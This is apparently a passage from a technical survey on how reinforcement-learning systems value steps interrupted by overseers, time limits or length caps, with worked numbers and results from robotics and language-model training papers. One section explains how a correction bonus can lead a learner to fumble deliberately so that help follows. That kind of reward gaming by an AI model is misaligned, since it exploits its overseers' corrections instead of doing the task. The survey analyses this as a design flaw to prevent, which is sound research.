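When an overseer cuts a run short, the learner's program must assign a value to the last step. It can treat the interruption as the end of the task or bootstrap from the estimated value of the state the learner had reached. Some designers instead give a penalty because they assume an intervention means something went wrong, and others add a bonus because they want the learner to copy the correction.

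The column of three squares shows how much these choices can change the learner's estimates. With a discount factor of 0.9, its estimates for "down" were 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from top to bottom. Suppose an overseer lifts the learner out on a quarter of its steps from the second square to the third, and the third square's estimate stays at 1.

| Scoring of the cut | Interrupted step counts as | Estimate for second square | Estimate for first square |
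|---|---|---|---|
| End of the task | 0 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Bootstrap | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Penalty of 1, then bootstrap | −0.1 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Penalty of 1, then end | −1 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Bonus of 0.5, then bootstrap | 1.4 | 1.03 | 0.92 |

Only bootstrapping gives the task's true values. The bonus pushes the second square's estimate above 1, which is more than any run can earn. "Down" is still the best move in every row, so all five greedy learners would behave identically, and counting how often they reached the exit would show no difference between them. Most experiments on interrupted runs measure only this kind of success, and few compare the estimates with the true values.

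More frequent interruptions do change the behaviour. With a penalty and no bootstrapping, the estimated value of "down" in the second square falls below zero once the overseer interrupts more than 47 percent of those steps. The learner would then leave by the top exit, which gives zero reward.

### Time limits

A time limit is the simplest kind of cut, because it depends only on elapsed time. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues distinguished two kinds of limit in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Some limits are part of the task, as in a race that lasts ten minutes. There is no reward after the limit, and the learner needs to know how much time remains. Developers impose others only during training, to give the learner more varied starting points. The run could have continued, so the learner should bootstrap at the limit as it does after any other step.

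The experiment used a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and runs stopped after three steps. A Q-learning agent that treated the time limit as a real end always headed for the nearer goal. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to head for the goal worth 50, even from squares too far away to reach it in a single run.

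A formula in the paper gives the size of the error in the estimates. Without a time limit, a square two steps from the larger goal has a value of 47.5, and one three steps away has a value of 46.0. If the learner treats the time limit as the end of the task, its estimates fall to 31.3 and 19.7, because about a third of the visits to each square come on the last step of a run. The error grows with distance because each square's estimate depends on its neighbour's.

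Pardo and colleagues also plotted value estimates for a learner balancing a pole for a fixed 1,000 steps. When the learner received the remaining time as an input, its estimate correctly declined as the end approached. Without that input, it learned a single average for the whole run.

The rest of the paper's evidence is about performance. In a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot, a learner that bootstrapped at the limit trained on runs of only 200 steps and could then hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. A learner that treated the time limit as real instead threw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance. This is sensible in a race, but it would make a robot that has to keep going fall over.

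*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface between learners and simulated tasks, makes the distinction explicit. It calls an ending *termination* if it depends on the situation reached and *truncation* if it comes from a time limit. The learner bootstraps after truncation but not after termination. An earlier study of simulated walking, *Learning to Locomote* (2020), found significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, particularly for two simulated bodies that often lasted until the limit.

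Developers can also let training runs continue past the nominal limit, which helps learners that add up the rewards from a whole run. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that if no single reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, $n$ extra steps leave at most $r_{\max}\gamma^{n}/(1-\gamma)$ of the reward uncounted. With rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a run can be worth up to 100, and about 460 extra steps reduce the uncounted reward to at most 1.

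Pardo and colleagues argue that bootstrapping is valid after any early stop that the environment did not cause, which would include an overseer's, but that the learner needs a reliable estimate for the situation where the run stopped. A clock stops runs in many places, so the learner usually sees on other runs what happens after each of them. But an overseer may always stop the run in the same place. If the learner in the column never gets to act on the third square, that square's estimate stays at its starting value of zero. Bootstrapping then gives $0.9\times0=0$, the same as if the program had treated the cut as the end.

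### Answers that reach a length limit

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning set a maximum length for each answer. A model that is still reasoning at the limit has given no final answer, so the program that checks answers usually marks it wrong. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off around 40 percent of the model's answers at the start of training. Each of these scored zero, even if the model would have reached the correct answer with more tokens.

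This scoring rule teaches the model to write less. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of the answers initially exceeded the 3,072-token limit, and that share fell during training. Shorter answers suit a developer with a fixed budget, but the rule discourages long answers regardless of how good their reasoning is.

*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses this in two ways. It masks cut-off answers, so that they have no effect on the update. Adding this to a basic method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30 to 36 percent. It also applies a penalty that starts before the limit. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens would score 0.5 instead of 1. Adding the penalty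 raised the AIME score from 38 to 41 percent. The researchers added their changes one after another, so the gains might differ in another order.

Later results for masking are mixed. *VL Norm* (2025) reports that neither masking nor the gradual penalty helped on an arithmetic puzzle, and that masking produced the longest answers, probably because the model was no longer penalized for exceeding the length limit. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, more masking also made answers grow faster. When every cut-off answer was masked, performance rose quickly and then declined. It was more stable and ended higher when only some were masked, chosen partly by whether they were repetitive.

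In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) explain how masking can go wrong. They study a common design that trains an *actor* network to write answers and a *critic* network to predict their scores. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the critic's prediction and less likely if it scores below. Developers who mask cut-off answers can hide them from the actor alone or from both networks.

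Suppose a model finishes half of its answers to a problem. The finished answers score 0.6 on average, and the unfinished ones score 0. A critic trained on all the answers predicts a score of 0.3. A critic trained only on the finished ones predicts 0.6, the same error that deleting interrupted runs causes. If the model then finishes an answer that scores 0.5, training with the first critic makes that answer more likely, because it scored 0.2 above the prediction. Training with the second critic makes it less likely, because it scored 0.1 below the prediction, even though 0.5 is well above the model's average of 0.3.

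For an accurate critic, Zhou and colleagues derive the general rule. Let $C$ mean that the model finishes its answer, $V_C$ the average score of finished answers and $V$ the average of all answers. Hiding cut-off answers from the actor alone changes the policy in the direction

$$\nabla E[R\mid C]+(V_C-V)\,\nabla\log P(C).$$

The first term improves the answers that the model finishes. The second makes finishing more likely, as long as finished answers score better than average. If the critic isn't trained on the cut-off answers either, its prediction is $V_C$, so the second term disappears and nothing in the update favours finishing.

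One experiment compared the three options on a 9-billion-parameter model learning to solve open-ended programming problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When cut-off answers were hidden from both networks, the finished answers kept improving, but the share of cut-off answers approached 100 percent and overall reward stayed low. When nothing was hidden, reward collapsed repeatedly. Hiding cut-off answers from the actor alone worked best, though reward still dropped suddenly late in training.

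These experiments measured reward and length. The claim that the critic is biased comes from the derivation, which treats a whole answer as a single action, and may not hold exactly when the critic makes a prediction at every token. Masking only for the actor also didn't make training reliable. In a repeat of the programming experiment, two of the three runs that used this mask collapsed. On a mathematics task, the same mask gave a best score of 60.7 percent, compared with 64.1 percent without masking. Zhou and colleagues' full method reached 65.5 percent, but it also changes how the critic learns from noisy scores, so the improvement can't be attributed to the mask alone.

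*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) also bootstraps. It assumes that one more token would hardly change the expected score, and uses the critic's estimate at the last token in place of the missing outcome. Cuts at random points are easier to correct. *PS-PPO* (2026) leaves everything after a random point in each answer out of the update, and divides each remaining token's contribution by its chance of being included, so the average update is the same as if the whole answer were used.

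### Intervention as a penalty

A person usually steps in for a reason, unlike a length limit, which applies to every answer. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the decision to intervene as the only source of reward, in place of the task's own reward. The learner gets −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. The overseer's corrections don't have to be good. The paper's example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to copy the driver would learn to brake hard, but one trained to avoid interventions should learn to keep out of such situations.

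The learner's value estimate is therefore minus the discounted number of future interventions. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action taken ten steps before the penalised one has an estimate of about −0.90 if no other interventions follow. Because the estimate doesn't measure the task's reward, comparing it with the task's true values can show only whether it ranks actions in the right order. Luo and colleagues made this comparison on a six-by-six grid. The learned values differed from the true ones, but both led to the same moves along the route from start to goal.

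In their main experiments, they used two simulated overseers. The *value-based* overseer had a separate value function for judging the learner. It intervened with a probability of about 95 percent when its own action would have been clearly better than the learner's, and about 5 percent otherwise. The random overseer ignored what the learner was doing. Luo and colleagues define three settings for it, in which it controls 30, 50 or 85 percent of steps. In the 30 percent setting, it waits between one and ten steps and then takes over for one to five. In the 85 percent setting, it waits one or two steps and takes over for 12 to 16. (These waiting times work out nearer to 35, 63 and 90 percent.)

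The table compares the two overseers on three simulated tasks: turning a pen in a robot hand, walking and hopping. The last column gives the scores of a learner that imitates corrections. Pen scores are success rates. For walking and hopping, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Task | Overseer's own level | RLIF, value-based | RLIF, random | Imitation, random (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 74 |
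| Pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 29 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 9 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Walking | 70 | 100 | 76 | 70 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 87 |
| Hopping | 40 | 108 | 104 | 43 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 24 |

Value-based interventions did better than random ones in every row, and the advantage was usually largest when the overseer was bad at the task. When the overseer intervenes at random, each of the learner's actions has the same chance of a penalty, so the penalties don't show which action is better. The learner can still reduce them by copying the overseer, because the overseer's own steps apparently bring no penalty. That would explain the walking results, where RLIF with random interventions scored almost the same as imitation. It doesn't fit the hopping results, perhaps because the learner also started with 50 runs by an expert.

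The experiment doesn't show how the intervention rate affects learning. The published results have a single column for RLIF with random interventions, with no rate listed, and the 85 percent figures are for the imitation methods. The value-based overseer also intervened less as the learner improved, so the two overseers differed in how often they intervened as well as when.

Luo and colleagues found better evidence that timing matters by varying the overseer's judgement. On the walking task, they kept an overseer whose own level was 20 and replaced the value function it used to judge the learner. The learner scored 103 with a good value function, 67 with a mediocre one and 34 with a poor one.

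Real people may not time their penalties so well. If they react to stalls, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, the penalty often falls on an ordinary action, and the learner has to work out from many runs which earlier steps caused the stall. In their trial with four supervisors, which allowed 8,000 or 12,000 steps, RLIF was one of the two algorithms that failed to learn. But it worked with a human operator in the original RLIF study. After about 20 minutes of training, a robot arm inserted a peg correctly in all 20 test trials, and in a second task it unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20.

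### Intervention as a bonus

Teegavarapu and colleagues' algorithm, Q-OIL, keeps the task's reward and adds a bonus to each step that a person controls. The bonus makes the robot more likely to try what the person did. Unlike pure imitation, Q-OIL lets the robot drop the correction later if something else earns more reward.

The danger is that bootstrapping also passes the bonus back to whatever the robot did before the person stepped in. Suppose a robot can either reach straight for a can, which leads to a reward of 1 and is worth 0.9 after discounting, or fumble and get stuck, after which a person corrects it. The correction is worth 0.9 from the stuck position, so fumbling is worth $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, and the robot should reach straight for the can.

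A bonus of 0.5 for the correction raises its estimate to 1.4. With a single critic, the estimate for fumbling becomes $0.9\times1.4=1.26$, higher than the 0.9 for reaching, and the robot learns to get stuck because help follows. In this example, any bonus above 0.1 reverses the choice.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The *task critic*, $Q_{\text{task}}$, learns from the task's reward alone. The *optimistic critic* includes the bonus $b$ but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

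$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{person in control}]+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

The robot chooses actions using the optimistic critic. That critic still estimates the correction at $0.5+0.9=1.4$, but it estimates fumbling at $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, because the task critic was never trained on the bonus.

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the two designs on three simulated robot tasks, using a simulated overseer and bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With two critics, the success rate was stable across the whole range, but with one it fell as the bonus grew. They examined the value estimates only in a toy task on a 20-by-20 grid. With a single critic, the bonus spread to all the squares the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck on its way to the goal. With two critics, the estimates rose steadily towards the goal and the learner reached it.

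The baseline combines imitation of corrections with ordinary reinforcement learning and differs from the method only in lacking the bonus, so comparing them on two real tasks shows what the bonus adds. A two-armed robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50 percent of attempts with the bonus and in none without it. It poured coffee beans from a test tube successfully in 70 percent of attempts with the bonus and 30 percent without it, though the pouring test had only ten attempts per method. In both tasks, people controlled the robot for less of the training when the method included the bonus.

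The researchers argue that the bonus causes no lasting bias, because interventions become rarer as the robot improves. But the bias in the optimistic critic fades slowly, because the robot keeps learning from stored data. If people control 20 percent of the first 10,000 steps and none after that, 2 percent of the stored steps still have a bonus after 100,000 steps. The bias would persist if the overseer kept intervening.

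### Where to put the penalty

A person who takes over a robot may need time before their corrections are good. In *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots from XPENG Robotics, operators used motion-capture equipment to control the robot's whole body and both hands. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the hand back at first. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and distinguishes it from the recovery that follows.

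The robot loses 1 point per step until the task is complete, and 500 points for a failure. It also loses 500 points for an intervention, which the program deducts at the end of the adaptation stage. Suppose an operator spends 40 steps adapting and then 60 finishing the task. If the program deducted the penalty at takeover, only about 100 points of losses would follow the first adaptation step, and the learner would value that step as if it were part of a successful run. Deducting the penalty 40 steps later raises those losses to about 600 points, so the step gets a low value while the recovery steps keep their good values.

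The researchers tested this on a robot that had to erase marks from a whiteboard, with 20 trials per setting. They also varied the critic's horizon, the number of steps of actual reward it adds up before using its own estimate for the rest.

| Critic's horizon | Penalty charged | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | End of adaptation | 80% |
| 50 steps | End of adaptation | 65% |
| 50 steps | Start of intervention | 50% |

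The longer horizon accounts for 15 points of the drop from 80 to 50 percent, and moving the penalty accounts for the other 15. The penalty's effect is a difference of only three trials, which could easily be chance, and the researchers did not test an early penalty with the shorter horizon. They measured only success in this experiment, so the explanation that an early penalty inflates the value of hesitant movements is plausible but untested.

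Other results from the same study support the idea that hesitation does harm. A robot that imitated every correction did worse on both of the study's tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated as the operators had. A late boundary, however, penalises some of the operator's first useful movements. The researchers consider this the smaller risk because their critic gives extra weight to the best outcomes in the data, which would amplify the error if hesitation were scored as recovery.

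## Experiments that vary the number, length and delay of interventions

When an operator hesitates after taking over, the start of the correction is bad training data. Taking over late can make the whole correction bad training data, because the learner sees how to recover from trouble but not how to avoid it.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, tested delayed interventions on a simulated humanoid. The learner used HG-DAgger, a standard method in which an expert takes control at will and the learner copies the expert's actions. The expert was a program that added up the squared differences between the learner's recent actions and its own, and took over when the total passed a threshold.

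The expert takes over later when the threshold is higher. If the expert remembers about 30 steps and the learner's error is 0.1 per step, the expert takes over at the fifth step with a threshold of 0.45 and at the twentieth with a threshold of 1.95. With a threshold of 4, the expert never takes over, because the error over 30 steps adds up to only about 3.

Zhu and his co-workers trained the learner on three equally large sets of expert data that differed in their average delay.

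| Delay of the corrections | Reward | Termination measure (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3343 | 6.69 |

High delay reduced the reward by a fifth and tripled the termination measure. The rewards have standard deviations between 194 and 323, so the difference between average and high delay is modest, but the difference between low and high delay is clear.

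The researchers explain the result with the example of a robot that leaves its path and heads for a tree. If the expert steps in just before the crash, the learner sees how to avoid trees but not what to do when it first strays, so it will probably stray again. Late corrections might have shown the learner a wider range of situations, but in this experiment any such benefit was smaller than the harm.

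### When the learner takes silence for approval

Delay can do more damage if the learner also draws conclusions from the overseer's inaction. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), an older method, treats the steps just before an intervention as bad and steps without one as good. This is reasonable if the overseer is prompt, but if the overseer is late, the learner counts the original mistake as good because no one intervened at the time.

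Zhu and colleagues tested EIL with human overseers on a simulated four-lane highway. It produced the fastest driver of the five methods, but every run ended early, for example in a collision or off the road. The driver covered an average distance of 130 units, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger, whose runs ended early 85 percent of the time. The researchers had already softened EIL so that it didn't count the 30 steps before an intervention as good. Treating all 30 as bad had also worked poorly, probably because they include both good and bad actions.

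EIL did not fail everywhere. At a simulated roundabout it ended 30 percent of runs early, compared with 36 percent for HG-DAgger.

In the researchers' own method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), the overseer rates each delay from 1 to 4. A 1 means the learner had made only a minor mistake, and a 4 means the overseer was too late to save the run. If an overseer stepped in at level 2, the driving just before that must have contained more error than any stretch that an overseer at level 1 or 2 allowed to continue. It may not have been worse than a stretch allowed at level 3, since that overseer tolerated more error. The program uses many of these comparisons to estimate a penalty for each action. The policy then learns to copy the expert where there is expert data and to avoid high-penalty actions everywhere.

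On the highway, LfDI reduced the share of runs that ended early to 34 percent. Label quality mattered, since the share was 58 percent when the program replaced the overseers' ratings with the delay they had been aiming for. Some of the improvement also came from extra runs without an overseer. When those runs were left out, the share was 50 percent.

In the humanoid experiment with high-delay data, LfDI earned a reward of 3863, recovering about 63 percent of the reward HG-DAgger lost when delay went from low to high. A similar method that learned costs without delay ratings recovered about 30 percent, so the ratings seem to account for roughly half of LfDI's recovery.

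### How late people are, and what lateness costs

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently people time their interventions. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second across viewings of the same video. For one operator, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A learner could correct for a constant delay by shifting every label back by the same amount, but that doesn't work when the delay varies this much.

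A task can also fail because the takeover comes too late. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) tested language models on simulated household tasks, with a cheap model starting each task and a stronger one taking over. The experiment used 75 tasks that the cheap model had failed and the strong model could do alone, and a third model had recommended when to hand over each one. The strong model solved 56 of the tasks when it took over three actions before the recommended moment, 52 at that moment and 47 three actions after it. Neither model was learning, so this effect of delay is separate from the one Zhu, Meger and Dudek measured.

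An expert who does the whole task doesn't show how to recover from the learner's mistakes. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained coding models on runs in which a stronger model took over from a weaker one at a random turn among roughly the first 30. The trained models solved 13 to 14 percent more problems than models trained on runs the stronger model did alone. In one run, the weaker model spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the stronger one took over and fixed it.

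Waiting 29 turns to intervene did little harm in the search task because a failed search can be abandoned at any point, but there is much less time to intervene once a humanoid has started to fall.

### Long interventions that end in success

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues describe HIL-SERL, a system in which a person corrects a robot arm while it learns tasks such as inserting a memory card. They advise operators against "persistently providing long sparse interventions that lead to task successes". They say these interventions inflate the robot's value estimates, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable.

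The main article presents this as advice, without supporting measurements. It doesn't compare long interventions with short ones, or the estimates with the rewards that followed. The researchers report that their early interventions were long and sparse, and became shorter as the robot improved. Their robots still reached a 100 percent success rate, so the warning must be about continuing long interventions too far into training.

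The HIL-SERL paper doesn't explain why the value estimates are inflated, but it is probably because the person steps in before the robot can fail. Suppose a person always takes control 20 steps before the card is in, and always succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's first action has a value of about 0.82. If the robot alone would succeed from there one time in ten, the value under its own policy is only about 0.08. A neural network may give the robot's untried actions a value close to that of the person's similar ones, and the robot has no failures to bring the estimate down. Bootstrapping then passes the high value back to earlier steps. HIL-SERL also gives corrections extra weight, because half of each training batch comes from a store that contains only demonstrations and corrections.

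Later work provides some support. Zhang and colleagues saw overestimated values when training real robots, which often returned to bad positions even after repeated corrections. They list several causes, including having little new data for each update, which means that long interventions are only one possible cause. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that lowers inflated values in intervention data. On an insertion task, the robot succeeded 90 percent of the time after 30 minutes of training with this correction and 60 percent without it. The part that the researchers removed for this comparison also identifies poor stretches of a run, so the lower success rate is only indirect evidence of inflated values.

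Keeping only successful takeovers can create a different problem. In *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a teacher model took over from a small language model partway through a task and continued to the end. Training on all of these takeovers gave 30.75 percent accuracy on multi-turn tasks, while training only on those that passed a success check gave 16.5 percent. Only 37.2 percent passed, and the hardest recoveries were among those removed. This resembles the bias from deleting interrupted runs, although losing almost two-thirds of the data could lower accuracy even if the takeovers were removed at random.

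### Twenty steps in one block, two or four

A long interruption can also harm a learner that has finished training. Conrad and colleagues measured this in drones that remember recent observations by comparing pairs of simulated flights. Both flights in a pair had the same starting conditions and random seed for the traffic, but an override interrupted only one. In the main comparison, overrides lasted 10 or 20 steps (one or two seconds) and began at step 100 or 140, with 500 pairs for each combination.

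The main measure is the *lost-success rate*, the share of pairs in which the interrupted drone fails and the other succeeds. The analysis excludes pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps after it, since the overseer may have caused the collision.

Longer overrides did more harm. When the overseer steered towards other aircraft, the lost-success rate rose from 25 percent with 10-step overrides to 30 percent with 20-step overrides. When it flew straight or followed a basic avoidance rule, the rate rose from 18–20 percent to 23 percent.

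Another experiment divided the interruption into blocks.

| Overrides | Total steps overridden | Lost-success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 5 steps | 20 | about 30% |
| Two of 10 steps | 20 | 37% |
| One of 20 steps | 20 | 48% |
| Three of 10 steps | 30 | about 35% |

If the flights were equally long, the first three rows would have the same intervention rate by steps, yet the single block did much more harm than the four short ones. A third 10-step override made no clear difference. The length of the longest block therefore predicted harm better than the total length did, perhaps because the drone's memory partly recovered between blocks.

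The lost-success rate overstates the net harm because it ignores pairs in which only the interrupted drone succeeds. If the interrupted and uninterrupted flights each succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of each other, the rate would be 16 percent even though the override had no effect on average. This matters less when comparing schedules, because the rate overstates the harm for all of them. The rate also differs between experiments. For a single 20-step override, it is 48 percent in the table but at most 30 percent in the main comparison.

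An override moves the drone off course and also changes its memory. To separate these effects, Conrad's team copied the memory of an interrupted drone into its uninterrupted twin, leaving the twin's position and current observation unchanged. The collision rate rose by 4.6 percent (probably percentage points), so altered memory can cause collisions even without displacement. But the copied memory came from a drone that had flown a different path, and this mismatch may have contributed to the increase. The researchers conclude that both displacement and memory contribute to the harm from overrides. Clearing the memory when the drone regained control made collisions more frequent because it also erased useful information.

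All of the measured harm occurred in use, after training had ended. Every policy, including the standard one, was trained with the same schedule of overrides, which lasted 5 to 20 steps and occurred in a share of runs that rose from zero to half. The experiment therefore shows how the length and number of interruptions affect a trained drone, but not how they affect what a drone learns.

### How much intervention during training

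Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, varied the schedule of interventions during training. Their task was a car with a weak engine that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Without help, a learner ends up standing still, because using the engine reduces its reward. The overseer was a set of rules written by a language model, which adjusted the car's actions during one stretch of training.

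The researchers started this stretch after 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps, and in a separate comparison made it 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps long. Earlier starts worked better, and a moderate length worked best. They suggest that a short stretch has too little effect among the rest of the stored data, and that a long one keeps a competent learner from finding something better. Starting early may not suit every task. On a simulated humanoid, they found guidance most effective once the learner had basic balance, although they didn't vary the starting point there.

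Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, also found that a moderate number of interventions worked best, in their case with physical robot arms. Their overseer was a program that guided the arm back when it strayed more than 2 centimetres from a demonstrated path. Reducing the limit to half a centimetre caused more interventions, and raising it to 4 centimetres caused fewer. Both changes made the robot worse at learning to insert a plug.

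Liu and colleagues also tested when to stop helping a robot that was learning to open a drawer. Normally the program stopped intervening for good after a successful run with fewer than ten interventions. When it never stopped, performance peaked at about 19,500 steps and then declined. A looser rule, which ended the help after a successful run with fewer than 50 interventions, also did worse than the normal one. They suggest that performance declined because the robot came to rely on the corrections, or because the program mistook the robot's small movements for being stuck and kept interrupting. The second would be a fault in the program, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

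The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the schedule of interventions. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), a filter replaced unsafe actions throughout training. After the researchers removed it, a policy trained with one standard algorithm collided in 98.3 percent of runs, while a policy trained with another, which stays closer to the actions in its data, collided in 8 percent. Neither policy collided in the training setting when the researchers also trained it to imitate the filtered behaviour.

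At the other extreme, Luo, Xu and colleagues gave a robot no corrections, but 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. Its success rate fell from 100 to 48 percent at inserting a memory card and to zero at fitting a car dashboard. In *PreferenceFlow* (2026), the robot's policy stayed fixed while a second model learned from human interventions how to guide it. With 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 intervention runs per task, average success was 69, 78.5, 83.5, 87, 89 and 90.5 percent. Success rose with the amount of correction data, but these figures don't measure the effect of frequency, since a person could supply 50 corrections over 100 runs or over 1,000.

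A schedule also has to specify what happens after a correction. In *RaC* (2025), robots that learned by imitation improved more when each run ended after the human correction than when the robot took over again. The researchers suspect that the later part of a continued run contains situations that neither the person nor the robot would have reached alone. Ending runs early is less risky for systems that only imitate than for those that estimate future rewards, because the missing rewards can distort those estimates.

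### What the experimenters could not hold fixed

These researchers set the schedules themselves, so they can attribute differences in the results to the schedule more confidently than researchers working from logs can. But changing one part of a schedule usually changes another. A higher intervention rate, for instance, requires more frequent or longer interventions. In the RLIF experiments, the random overseer with the highest rate also had the longest takeovers. Zhu, Meger and Dudek used equally large datasets, but a learner with a tolerant overseer still spends more steps on its own between corrections.

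Most of the overseers in these experiments were programs, which follow a schedule more reliably than people do. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of human interventions significantly affected learning, and that operators could not strictly follow the procedure meant to standardise that timing.

These experiments measured rewards, success rates and collisions. None compared a learner's value estimates with the true values at different intervention rates, so they don't measure bias directly. A simulation could measure it by training copies of a learner under the same overseer and randomly ignoring a different share of the overseer's requests for each copy, much as Orseau and Armstrong's cap does. Running each copy's final policy without intervention would then show how far its value estimates were off.

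## Experiments with rules for when to intervene

Most researchers who design rules for intervening want to save people's time. Someone supervising a learning robot has to watch it constantly, even though it needs help only now and then. The usual solution is a program that decides when to call the person or makes the correction itself.

### Doubt, novelty and risk

One early approach gives the expert control whenever the learner's action differs from the expert's by more than a fixed amount. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) reports that this rule alone is too cautious in some situations and not cautious enough in others. It adds a "doubt rule" that also gives the expert control when several copies of the learner disagree, which tends to happen in situations unlike the training data. On a simulated running robot, combining the two rules produced a better learner and made the combined learner-expert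 system safer.

*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) triggers human intervention in situations that are novel or risky, and the developer limits how often this may happen. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) calibrates the learner's uncertainty. The learner predicts a range for the expert's next action, and in the long run these ranges contain the actual action at the intended rate, even if the expert responds only some of the time. When the expert's behaviour changes, the learner queries the expert more often.

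### Predicted disagreement

A learner's uncertainty does not always match its need for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from a driving simulator in which the car ahead suddenly turned right. The expert would have intervened, but the learner's uncertainty was low, so it didn't request help. Elsewhere, its uncertainty was high on a bend it could already handle.

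The AIM method trains a network to predict whether the expert would object. In each situation where the expert has acted, the network learns a score of −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the learner's current action if it is clearly different. Bootstrapping passes these scores back to earlier steps, so the learner can ask for help before it makes a mistake. It asks when the score for its action is higher than 95 percent of the scores from situations it has previously handled alone. It takes back control once its action is close enough to the expert's.

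The intervention rate fell during training. Cai and his co-authors argue that this happens automatically, because the scores fall as the learner comes to agree with the expert. Lower scores can't fully explain the drop, because the threshold falls with them and about 5 percent of the stored situations always lie above it. The rate may also have fallen because takeovers became shorter.

The table shows results after at most 2,000 steps of expert control.

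| Method | Driving: success | Driving: steps under expert control | Grid task: success | Grid task: steps under expert control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 55% | 38% | 36% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 21% | 42% | 27% |
| AIM | 82% | 24% | 63% | 9% |
| The expert alone | 84% | – | 78% | – |

On the driving task, experts intervened in a slightly larger share of steps with AIM than with ThriftyDAgger, so AIM's advantage there came from better timing. The experts were trained networks, which are more consistent than people.

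Cai and his co-authors also tried treating the labels as rewards, with −1 for the learner's action and +1 for the expert's at each intervention. Success on the driving task fell from 82 to 61 percent.

### Lack of progress

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, use a program that steps in when a robot arm stops making progress, which is also when the people recorded by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to take over. A network estimates progress $V_t$, from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at completion. If $\epsilon$ is the progress expected per step and $\Delta V$ is the actual change, the risk score over the last $K$ steps is

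$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon-\Delta V_{t-i}\big],$$

where $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight.

Suppose the program's expected progress is 0.02 per step and it weights the last five steps equally. A robot that has been stuck at the halfway point for five steps scores $0.5\times5\times0.02=0.05$. If it had stalled for only one of those steps and moved normally in the other four, it would score 0.01. A five-step stall at 90 percent completion also scores 0.01. The program therefore allows brief pauses and is slower to intervene near the end of the task.

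When the score is high enough, the program looks up the most similar past intervention and steers the arm towards a good position that the arm reached later in that run. A person can still take over.

On five real tasks, people controlled 14.6 percent of training steps with this program and 34.3 percent without it. Average success rose from 81 to 88 percent, but each task had only 20 test runs, so the increase could be chance. The drop in human control is more convincing because it was large on every task.

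The 14.6 percent figure excludes the program's corrections, which also replace the learner's actions. The learner may have been overridden about as often as before, but by a program instead of a person.

The progress estimates are also biased. In the training data, labels rise steadily from 0 to 1 over a successful run and stay at 0 throughout a failed one. A failed run that went well until the last moment gets the same labels as one that made no progress. Deng's team acknowledges that poor estimates could make the program intervene too early or too late.

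In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a successor, the intervening program keeps learning during training. This could improve its interventions, but it would also make them harder to correct for afterwards, because the rule for when to intervene keeps changing.

### When to hand control back

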